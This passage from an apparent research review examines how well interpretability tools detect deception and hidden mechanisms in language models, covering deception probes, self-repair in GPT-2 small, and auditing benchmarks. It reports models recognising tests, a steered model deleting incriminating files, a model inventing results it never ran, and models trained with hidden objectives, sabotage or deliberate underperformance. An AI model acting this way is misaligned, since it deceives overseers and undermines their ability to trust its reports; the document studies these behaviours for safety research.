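For half of the flags to be correct, the probe could wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 10,500 honest replies. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need more than 31,000 honest replies with no false alarms, and those replies would have to resemble the ones the model gives in real use. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false alarms may be a problem in deployment. They become more likely in long tasks if the probe checks every step. If errors are independent and the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent per step, an honest run of 100 steps has a 63 per cent chance of at least one alarm.

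A weak flag can still be useful if a second check follows it. If that check has the same error rates as the probe and its errors are independent of the probe's, about 47 per cent of the replies that both flag will be deceptive. But if the second check also flags fiction as lying, it will repeat many of the probe's false alarms.

### From reading to intervention

These results all concern monitoring and don't establish where in the model a lie originates. Layer choice had little effect in the study by Natarajan and colleagues, which suggests that the useful signal is present in several layers, so a probe's success at one layer is weak evidence that the lie originates there. To show where it originates, researchers would have to intervene on the suspected mechanism.

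Anthropic has published an experiment of this kind on whether a model recognises that it is being tested. This affects any test of deception, because a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would in real use. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the report published with the model in September 2025, describes 100 invented scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave. In one, it could delete incriminating files during a maintenance window when nobody would log the action. Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, and more than 80 per cent of the time it said that it was probably in a test.

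The researchers then chose 14 directions that seemed related to tests, fakery or fiction. They found some by looking for features that had grown stronger during training, and others by subtracting the activations for a statement such as "the following is a real scenario" from those for its fictional counterpart. They pushed the model's activations away from one direction at a time. The table shows the results on three sets of scenarios.

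| Scenarios | Replies that mentioned a test, before the change | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the invented temptations, every direction made the model mention tests less often. Ten random directions had a smaller effect on these mentions and caused no misaligned actions, which is evidence against the idea that any strong disturbance makes the model misbehave. The control was incomplete because the random directions matched the strength of the ten feature directions but not that of the four made by subtraction.

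Anthropic also admits that the change may have impaired the model's reasoning. In the example with the incriminating files, the altered model deleted them without discussing the decision, which was unusual. Some directions may also mix awareness of tests with ethical behaviour, although their apparent meanings make this less likely.

These directions may explain little of the model's behaviour in normal use, even if they can change it. Anthropic examined 1,000 replies from an earlier version of the model without altering its activations. Four of the features predicted which replies would be misaligned only slightly better than chance. The best-supported conclusion is that awareness of tests contributed to Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour in some scenarios, alongside other causes. Even its highest rate of misaligned actions on the invented temptations was below the 11 per cent that the previous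 model, Claude Sonnet 4, showed without any intervention.

Later research found signs of test awareness in other models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes could detect it in every model examined, with a best AUROC above 0.7. The paper also followed the Olmo models through training. The signal was present before assistant training began, grew during the first stage of that training, and then stayed stable, while the effect of steering kept growing at each later stage. Probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much the signal affects behaviour.

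Anthropic has since used a method that translates activations into ordinary sentences. *Claude knows when you're testing it*, a blog summary of this research by jeibros, reports unspoken awareness of being tested in 16 to 26 per cent of safety-test transcripts and less than 1 per cent of real conversations. If those figures are right, the models can detect a difference between the tests and real use.

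The same kind of reading can point to deception. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internals indicated awareness that these actions broke the rules. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives a more specific case. An early version of the model wrote two strategies for a computer game and reported that one had won decisively in its runs, although it had no means of running code. The translated activations at that point in the reply described an account of an invented experiment.

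The label in this case is unusually reliable because the transcript shows that the model ran nothing. But this is a single example from transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged, and the translation comes from another trained network, which may be wrong. Reading the internal state also doesn't show that it contributed to the false report. To show that, researchers would have to suppress the state and check whether the model stopped inventing results but could still write the code.

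## What happens when the component said to carry a behaviour is removed?

When researchers remove a component, other parts of the model can make up for the loss and hide how important the component was. Researchers have studied this effect, called self-repair, most closely in a task unrelated to safety, in which a model has to choose the right name to finish a sentence.

### Three heads that barely seem to matter

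GPT-2 small is an early language model with 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it usually continues with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, and others use this to shift attention away from that name. Three name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the end of the sentence.

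The usual measure of success is the answer margin, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". The model converts these scores, called logits, into probabilities. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found an average margin of 2.57, which makes "Mary" about 13 times as probable as "John". When they set the outputs of all three name movers to zero, the margin fell by only 0.28, and "Mary" was still about 10 times as probable.

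Wang and colleagues had found a similarly puzzling result. They replaced the name movers' outputs with averages from similar sentences about unrelated people, which removed the information about the right name but kept the grammar. The margin fell by only 5 per cent. They then searched the altered model for heads that now wrote the right name, and called the eight strongest backup name movers. Before the removal, four of these had behaved much like name movers. The other four had behaved differently, and one of them had tended to copy the wrong name.

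The table shows how much each group of heads added directly to the margin in the experiment by Gong and colleagues.

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The name movers supply most of the margin in the intact model. After their removal, the eight documented backup heads added 1.11 more than before, and the other heads added 1.17 more. The backups therefore account for only about half of the compensation.

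Part of the rest probably comes from two heads that normally lower the score of the name earlier heads have predicted. With the name movers gone, these negative heads have less to suppress. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) attributed 39 per cent of the self-repair in this task to these two heads. The backup heads instead raise the right name's score by attending more to it once the name movers are gone.

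### From one task to ordinary text

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how models recall facts and found that removing one attention layer made another compensate, even in models trained without dropout. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that the network learns to cope without them. Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout caused self-repair, but it can't be the whole explanation if self-repair also happens without it.

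Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then looked for the effect in ordinary text, removing one head at a time from models of several families. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

For example, suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit directly, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the other components added back more than the removed head had contributed, and the model's prediction improved.

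Part of this compensation comes from normalisation. Before a model converts the residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a measure of its size. A head that predicts the right token tends to push the stream in the same direction as other components, so removing it usually makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. If a logit of 15 loses the 0.5 that one head supplied, and the rest grows by 2 per cent, the new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a loss of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for roughly 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, although they treat the figure as a rough guide.

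In another mechanism, later neurons cancel part of what an earlier head has written. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often accounted for much of this effect, but which neurons they were varied between tokens. In the small model Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined.

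Rushing and Nanda also found that the "backup" heads of GPT-2 small sometimes move names in ordinary text with nothing removed, which suggests that they don't exist only to compensate for missing heads. One hypothesis is that many heads can do the same job, and the first of them also writes a signal that the job is done. Removing that head also removes the signal, so a later head does the job. Rushing and Nanda found some heads that fit this hypothesis, but other heads with basic functions did not seem to have replacements.

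They are not very worried that self-repair will prevent people from finding circuits. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, and self-repair is usually partial, so ablation should still identify most of the important heads. Ablation can miss an important head when the repair is complete, as it nearly was in the name task.

### Comparing a head before and after a removal

Gong and colleagues introduced conditional co-ablation to find backup components systematically. The method removes a set of already known components, called the primary set, and identifies which other components matter more once that set is gone.

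Let *S* be the primary set, *u* another head, and *z* the list of logits for every possible next token. Two comparisons show the effect of removing *u*, with *S* present and with *S* absent:

δ(*u*) = *z*(intact) − *z*(without *u*)

δ(*u* | *S*) = *z*(without *S*) − *z*(without *S* and *u*)

The score is the growth in the size of this effect:

score(*u*) = *E*[δ(*u* | *S*)] − *E*[δ(*u*)]

Here *E* measures how much a change *v* in the logits alters the model's output. For a single prompt it is

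*E*(*v*) = Σ *p*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ − *v̄*)²

where *p*ᵢ is the intact model's probability for token *i*, and *v̄* is the average change weighted by those probabilities. The team averages *E* over prompts. Changes to likely tokens count most, and adding the same amount to every logit counts for nothing, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are invisible without such a comparison. In a simplified model, let the output be

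*z* = base + [*q* + (1 − *q*)*b*]*w*

where *w* is the push towards the right answer, *q* is 1 if the primary set is present and 0 if not, and *b* is the activation of a backup, which is normally 1. In the intact model *q* is 1, so the term containing *b* vanishes. Removing the backup changes nothing, and neither does a slight change to its activation. An irrelevant component with the same activation would give exactly the same measurements. When *q* is 0, however, the output depends entirely on *b*, and removing the backup loses the whole of *w*.

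With three heads in the primary set, another head's effect may depend on any one of them, any pair, or all three together, which makes seven possible interactions. A further proof shows that the change from δ(*u*) to δ(*u* | *S*) equals the sum of all seven, so the team doesn't have to measure them separately. But interactions of opposite sign can cancel, so a score near zero doesn't rule out interactions.

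### Does the method find the known backups?

Gong and colleagues used the three name movers as the primary set and ranked the other 141 heads. The table gives each ranking's AUROC for distinguishing the eight documented backups from the rest, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Ranking by | State of the model | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing each head | Intact | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based estimate of that effect | Intact | 0.665 |
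| Effect of removing each head | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both states compared | 0.941 |
| Tendency to be active when the name movers are | Intact | 0.93 |
| Attention to the right name | Intact | 0.96 |

Comparing states clearly helps, but its lead over the best intact-state method is smaller than the figures of 0.941 and 0.665 suggest, because the methods in the last two rows also use only the intact model and do about as well. The proof shows that measuring a backup's own activation and effect can fail to reveal it, but researchers could detect the real backups if they knew the name movers or what kind of attention to look for. Even so, removing the heads most often active with the name movers resembled removing the documented backups less closely than removing the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did.

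A ranking with an AUROC of 0.941 can still have mistakes near the top. Only four of the eight documented backups were among the eight highest-scoring heads, and six were in the top 20.

The controls are more convincing. Any large disturbance might have made the same heads matter more, so the team searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that did about as much damage as the name movers, changed the output by a similar amount, and lay at a similar depth. Removing the 16 best matches gave an average AUROC of 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. When the team repeated the main test with the model's rescaling step held fixed, the AUROC rose to 0.983, so rescaling did not produce the result.

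Gong and colleagues tested whether high-scoring heads were responsible for the repair by removing the name movers and holding other heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that those heads could not respond to the removal. Holding the eight documented backups lowered the margin by a further 0.57. Holding the eight highest-scoring heads lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, though the random result varied a lot. Some of the apparent false positives may therefore be backups missing from the original list.

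The evidence from other settings is thinner. In twelve tests on four kinds of mechanism in GPT-2 small, the score agreed with the measured repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was 0.12. The team also tested eight other models on continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens. They removed the four heads most responsible, along with the ten others that scored highest. In every model, removing these ten did more damage than removing ten random heads, with an average ratio of 6.7. The average ratio was 6.9 for an existing gradient-based method that used only the intact model. None of these models has a documented list of backups, so nobody can calculate how many the team's method missed.

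### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the components that seem to compensate for the loss of the main one already respond to it in the intact model, usually by working against it. On this account, removing the main component ends that response and doesn't switch on any backups.

In one study, researchers asked four models with seven to nine billion parameters whether short statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in a single fact. In every model, one or two neurons, which the researchers called the core, carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the model's answer.

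Instead of deleting the core, the team moved its activation in steps towards the value it had on the partner statement. They measured each step as a dose:

λ = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ

Here *v* is the value the experimenter gives the neuron, *m* is the midpoint of its natural values on the original statement and its partner, and Δ is the partner value minus the original value. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the false partner, so that *m* is 4 and Δ is −4. Leaving it at 6 gives a dose of 1. Setting it to 4 gives 0, which removes the difference between true and false, and setting it to 2 gives −1. Setting it to zero, which looks like deletion, gives −2 and so pushes the neuron further than giving it the false statement's value. Replacing the activation with an average can also overshoot, and in the team's data the dose reached a magnitude of 5.1 on some statements.

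At each dose, the team replaced a later component's activation with its value on the partner statement and recorded how much support the correct verdict lost. This loss, *E*, is positive if the component was supporting the correct verdict and negative if it was working against it. The affine law, meaning a straight line that need not pass through zero, is

*E*(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is the component's contribution when the core carries no signal, and γ is the strength of its link to the core. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, whose contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. One with a positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on.

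For one neuron in Qwen 2.5 7B, the fitted line for true statements is *E* = −1.78 − 1.16λ, where λ is the dose. In the intact model (λ = 1), *E* is −2.94, so the neuron works strongly against the correct verdict. At a dose of 0, *E* is −1.78. An ablation study would count the difference of 1.16 as compensation, although the neuron still works against the correct verdict, only less strongly.

Of 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had a reliable slope: 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The team had chosen components whose weights linked them to words about truth and falsity, so counterweights may be less common among other components. Components whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82, but this alignment didn't predict whether a component was a counterweight or a relay.

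The linear law is only approximate. The team fitted each line to three doses, then tested it on two more between them. The lines explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variation, depending on the model. But interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted the new points about four times as well, and a quadratic curve about six times as well, judged by squared error relative to measurement uncertainty. The response also flattened once the dose passed −1. These results all come from one kind of question, with the verdict measured at a single token.

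### Recruited backups or standing links?

Ahmad and colleagues also tested their law on GPT-2 small. They changed the signal in two of the three name movers and examined ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes, and four of these were documented backups. One of the negative heads had the steepest slope, seven times the next largest.

Both teams found that rescaling explains little of the response and that the response is gradual. When Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' output in four equal steps, the average damage from also removing a backup rose almost linearly, as Ahmad and colleagues would predict, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104.

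Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant parts that become active when the primary set fails, whereas Ahmad and colleagues describe them as links that are active all along. Gong and colleagues use head 6 in layer 10 as their example of a dormant backup, because its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable slope for this head, but they left one name mover untouched. When they used the same reference values as for the larger models, all ten heads had reliable slopes.

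Some of the dispute is about words. A counterweight has a negative slope, but it doesn't have to oppose the right answer. The eight backups together added 0.57 to the margin in the intact model, so as a group they were neither opposing the name movers nor fully dormant. A straight line is also consistent with dormancy, because in the simplified model that Gong and colleagues used for their proof, the backup contributes (1 − *q*)*bw*, which rises linearly from zero as *q* falls.

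A better test would weaken all three name movers by 1, 2, 5 and 10 per cent and measure each backup separately, with the rescaling step held fixed. The backup's contribution should start to rise at the smallest reduction if the link is already active, but stay flat until some threshold if the backup has a switch. Neither team tried a reduction smaller than a quarter. Gong and colleagues' averages could also hide switches, because heads that switched on at different levels would together produce a smooth rise. Ahmad and colleagues haven't ruled out that a component with almost no link in the intact model could become active after a removal, which they accept would contradict their account.

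If every backup has a standing link, testers could look for likely backups by making small changes to the intact model, but if some have switches, testers would have to remove the main mechanism first.

### The cost of removing several parts at once

Under either account, removing one component at a time can miss redundancy. The next table compares the damage from removing a group of heads all at once with the sum of the damage from removing each head alone.

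| Heads removed | Sum of single removals | Removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group alone worsens performance by about 0.3, so each looks unimportant while the other is present. Removing both worsens it by 1.30. Testing every pair of heads can miss such redundancy, because if any one of three components is enough for a behaviour, only removing all three will stop it.

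The number of combinations grows quickly. Gong and colleagues removed GPT-2 small's 144 heads one at a time on 48 prompts, which took 2.9 seconds in total on one graphics processor. Doing the same for the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B took 180 seconds. At the same speed per removal, testing every combination would take roughly the following times.

| Heads removed at once | GPT-2 small | Time | Llama 3.1 8B | Time |
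|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 144 | 3 seconds | 1,024 | 3 minutes |
| Two | 10,296 | 3.5 minutes | 523,776 | 1 day |
| Three | 487,344 | 2.7 hours | 178 million | 1 year |
| Four | 17.2 million | 4 days | 45.5 billion | 250 years |

Testing every triple is therefore practical for a very small model. But GPT-2 small has about nine quadrillion possible sets of eleven heads, and testing them all would take about six million years. These figures also leave out neurons, which far outnumber heads.

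Conditional co-ablation avoids the search by starting from a known primary set. It needed only 283 runs of the model over the prompts to score all 141 candidates in GPT-2 small. Starting from just one of the three name movers still gave an AUROC of 0.94. Adding four irrelevant heads to the correct three lowered this to 0.74, and a wholly wrong set was useless. A search for backups therefore depends on the original claim about location being at least partly right.

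### What a completeness claim would have to survive

Wang and colleagues devised a test for this problem. They first checked that the proposed circuit worked without the rest of the model, and found that it reached 87 per cent of the whole model's average answer margin. This doesn't show that the circuit is complete, because if a model has two identical routes to an answer, a circuit that contains just one of them will also pass.

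They therefore also required the circuit and the model to respond alike to damage. For every set *K* of components within the circuit,

|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

should be small. With two identical routes, removing the known one leaves the circuit with nothing, while the model still works, so the difference is large. Even eleven heads have 2,048 possible subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. It included random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets chosen by a search algorithm.

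Gong and colleagues used a version of this test that removed only the name movers. The mismatch between circuit and model was 0.47 for a circuit without the backups, 0.30 with the documented backups, and 0.24 with the eight heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest. When the team removed all eleven documented heads from the full model, the right name still scored higher on 71 per cent of prompts, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Even in this small and closely studied model, researchers have not shown that they know every component that can produce the right name.

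A completeness claim is therefore easier to assess if it states which removals the researchers tried and on which prompts. For example, other researchers could test in minutes whether, on a given set of prompts, removing any one further head after the name movers are gone lowers the margin by less than 0.1. No one could check the broader claim that no other heads in a large model produce the answer.

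### Has anyone tested this on refusal or deception?

Neither Gong and colleagues nor Ahmad and colleagues tested refusal or deception. The true-or-false task comes closest, but it tests how a model judges a statement, not whether it knowingly gives a false one. Ahmad and colleagues conjecture that counterweights could explain why refusal partly survives the removal of a refusal direction.

Wollschläger and colleagues found several refusal directions, which each seem to contribute part of the refusal behaviour rather than serve as backups. A component whose effect on refusal grew after another was removed would be evidence of a backup.

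The dose may also matter for refusal. Removing a direction sets the activation along it to zero. If the average activation along a refusal direction were 6 for harmful requests and 2 for harmless ones, removal would push the activation well past the harmless value and put the model in a state that neither kind of request normally produces. This might help explain why removing a refusal direction from OLMo's weights stopped its refusals, while removing it at a single layer increased them. Checking would require measuring the dose in both experiments.

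Self-repair could lead a developer studying deception to dismiss a component that matters. If the model keeps lying after the developer removes a component, that component may still have been the main source of the lies.

Measuring how much of the behaviour survived would also be harder than in the name task, where the right answer is certain and the margin is the difference between two scores. Removing the name movers lowered that margin by 11 per cent. In one part of the Liars' Bench dataset, 34 per cent of the labels for lies did not match the results of a check, and labelling errors at that rate could easily hide a change of 11 per cent.

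## How well do interpretability tools find mechanisms that were planted on purpose?

Nobody has a full list of the components that can produce a refusal or a lie in an ordinary language model, so researchers can't count how many a tool misses. They can count misses if they plant a behaviour themselves. They train a model to behave in a chosen way, give the model to an investigator who doesn't know what they planted, and record how often the investigator finds the behaviour with and without the tool. As with fault seeding, the detection rate applies to natural behaviours only if those are about as easy to find as the planted ones.

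A fair test also includes models with nothing planted, because an investigator who reports sabotage in every model will catch every saboteur. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) used two such models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models that the team had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the benign ones. However, the team had not trained the saboteurs to conceal anything, and two benign models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate. A method that wrongly flagged 77 per cent of benign models would still clear both more than 5 per cent of the time.

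### Auditing games and AuditBench

In 2025, Anthropic ran an auditing game in which four teams of researchers investigated a model with a hidden objective. Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained it to favour whatever would score highly with reward models, which rate a language model's replies during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams identified the objective. People can't repeat such a game once they know the answer, so *AuditBench* used an AI agent to investigate 56 models.

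All 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The team planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model called PRISM-4 that had the behaviour, and the team then told them that they were PRISM-4.

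Sheshadri and colleagues report that, at first, conversation-trained models confessed to the behaviour on about 9 per cent of test prompts and document-trained models on about 51 per cent. The team had another model rewrite the confessions to remove the admissions, then trained the models on the rewritten versions. For half of the models, the training also penalised the original confessions, which cut the rates to about 1 per cent for conversation-trained models and 2 per cent for document-trained models.

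The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The team ran the investigator 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

| Extra tool | Successful runs |
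|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Prefilling with generated inputs | 51.6% |
| User sampling with generated inputs | 53.2% |
| Text completion with generated inputs | 58.0% |

The three most successful tools are black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's reply. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. In text completion, the model continues text that has no chat format. All three helped a great deal when a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time, but none helped when the agent had to devise the inputs itself.

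White-box tools, which read or change a model's internals, helped with only some models. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by between three and four percentage points on models with the stronger training.

The interpretability tools did best on particular behaviours. One model was sceptical about AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, raised the number to 14. Two of the black-box tools raised it to 15.

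Black-box tools may not have the same advantage elsewhere. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another auditing game from 2025 in which investigators without access to the models' internals could not identify those that deliberately underperformed. Text completion may also have succeeded partly because of how the behaviours were planted. It worked best on models trained on documents about their own behaviour, finding more than 80 per cent of the planted behaviours, and such models may simply continue a prompt with similar text. A behaviour that arose another way might leave no such text to recover.

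### When a tool finds evidence but the investigator doesn't

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent by having a language model judge whether each tool's output pointed to the planted behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but did not help the agent, a difference the team calls the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the explanation is that the agent made little use of some tools. It didn't try text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available. Other tools distracted it. With Petri's reports, the agent found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 by chatting alone, but it found a strong concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on these false leads.

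Good evidence did not always lead the agent to the right hypothesis. For a model that cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results, the sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. The gap is partly due to the agent, since a more capable one might have done better. Still, a score for a tool alone can overstate its practical value, just as a system can detect an error and then mishandle it.

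AuditBench counts misses but not false alarms, because every model has a planted behaviour and nine wrong guesses out of ten aren't penalized. It also tests only whether an investigator can name a behaviour. The team knows what it trained each model to do, but not which components do it, so AuditBench can't be used to check claims about location or completeness.

### Pando and the model's own explanation

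If a model explains itself when asked, an investigator may find the planted mechanism without learning anything from the model's internals. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by planting rules they knew exactly and setting how truthfully each model would explain its rule.

Researchers fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car or whether to violate a safety policy. Each decision depended on a small decision tree that used one to four of ten facts in the prompt. For example, a model might answer yes if oversight was low, logging was off and the estimated risk was above 70. A third of the models learned to give the true reason for their decisions, a third learned to give a false reason based on unrelated facts, and the rest did not learn to give a reason.

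An agent then saw ten decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a tool can improve the best possible predictions:

accuracy with the tool − accuracy without it ≤ √(*I*/2)

Here *I* is the information that the tool's output gives about the model's decision beyond the ten examples and any explanation. If the explanation already reveals the rule, *I* is close to zero, so even a perfect reading of the internals can't help.

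| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

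When the explanation was true, reading it worked best. Otherwise, the best tools were gradients, which measure how much a slight change to each part of the input would affect the answer, and relevance patching, which refines this idea. The logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations into the words they would predict, made almost no difference.

The team found a likely reason in the scores that each tool gave to the facts in the prompt. With relevance patching, about 56 per cent of the variation in scores depended on whether a fact was part of the rule. With the logit lens, only 2 per cent depended on that, while 47 per cent depended on which fact was being scored. The logit lens showed that a car's horsepower was in the prompt, but barely distinguished models that used horsepower from models that ignored it.

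The gain from relevance patching was also modest. A short program scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 per cent in the three settings without using the model's internals. It assumed that the rule was a decision tree and took a vote among the trees that fitted the ten examples. Relevance patching had a clearer advantage in identifying which facts mattered. When there was no explanation, it raised a score that penalises both missed and wrongly named facts from 61.6 to 78.4 per cent. But with four-fact rules, every method predicted only 57 to 61 per cent of decisions correctly.

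### Networks with known circuits

To test a claim about where a network performs a computation, researchers need to know which components perform it. One way to know this is to write the computation into the network. A compiler called Tracr turns a short program into a working transformer, the type of network used in language models, so every component has a known purpose. The resulting weights look unnatural, so the InterpBench collection contains networks retrained to resemble ordinary ones while keeping the same circuits.

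In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 of these networks to test whether AI agents could explain a circuit once they knew its location. The best agent at sorting components into five broad categories placed 79 per cent correctly, and the best at describing whole tasks described 83 per cent correctly. Describing individual components was harder, and no agent averaged above 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1.

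These networks perform small tasks such as counting and sorting, and their circuits have two components on average. The retraining also penalises any contribution from components outside the intended circuit. This makes the answer key trustworthy, but it probably removes unplanned backups like those that hid the importance of the name movers in GPT-2 small. A tool could therefore score perfectly on such a network and still miss redundancy in an ordinary model.

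Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, combined both kinds of test in a benchmark, mostly using ordinary models. Since nobody knows the true circuits in those, the benchmark measures how well a proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour:

*f* = [*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)] / [*m*(model) − *m*(nothing)]

Here *m* is the answer margin, and "nothing" means every component is overwritten with its value from a contrasting prompt. A circuit that matches the whole model has an *f* of 1. The team averaged the distance between *f* and 1 over circuits of many sizes, so a perfect method scores 0.

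They also trained one network with a known circuit for choosing the right name, so they could check each connection against that circuit and calculate an AUROC. The table compares some of the methods on this network and on GPT-2 small doing the same task.

| Method | Mismatch in GPT-2 small (best is 0) | AUROC with known circuit (best is 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Patching every connection separately | 0.02 | 0.28 |
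| Gradient estimate, using average activations | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Gradient estimate, averaged over several steps | 0.03 | 0.81 |

Patching every connection gave the best match to GPT-2's behaviour but did worse than guessing at identifying the connections built into the other network. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is slow, and that testing connections one at a time may miss their joint effects. A good match in one network therefore doesn't guarantee that a method will find the right components in another. The table doesn't prove that a circuit can match behaviour well and still be wrong, because the two results come from different networks.

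Another part of MIB tests whether a tool can find where a model stores an intermediate result, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The researchers patch the proposed part of the activations and check whether the answer changes as predicted. On school science questions in Gemma 2, directions trained for this purpose succeeded 76 per cent of the time on average. A selection of individual entries in the activation vector succeeded 63 per cent of the time, and sparse autoencoder features 54 per cent. The researchers assume that the model works out the position before it answers, but nobody built that step into the model.

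### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) presents a way to test explanations of natural behaviour without knowing the mechanism. A good explanation should help someone predict what the model will do if the prompt changes, and researchers can check the prediction by making the change.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B about a function, randomNum(10, 2), that returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. The model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 replies. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but the code did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. When the investigating agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 replies, so the misleading names were a cause of the mistake.

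The team ran thousands of such investigations and turned the results into claims that a certain edit would change a certain behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. Another AI agent read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It did this with and without three tools: activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary sentences.

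None of the tools improved the predictions, and this held for two models under study and for predicting agents from three companies. The team had Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, but this did not help. The tools' output did affect the agents' predictions, sometimes correcting one and about as often making one wrong. The output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but the natural-language autoencoder explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that had changed the behaviour.

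This is the most direct evidence on natural behaviour, but it covers only tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and activation patching because an agent could use them to approximate the experiment it was supposed to predict. Some outcomes may also be unpredictable without running the experiment, so the best achievable score is unknown. Finally, anyone who can edit the prompt can answer these questions without a tool, whereas developers want tools for questions that prompt edits can't settle, such as whether unspoken awareness of a test changed a model's behaviour.

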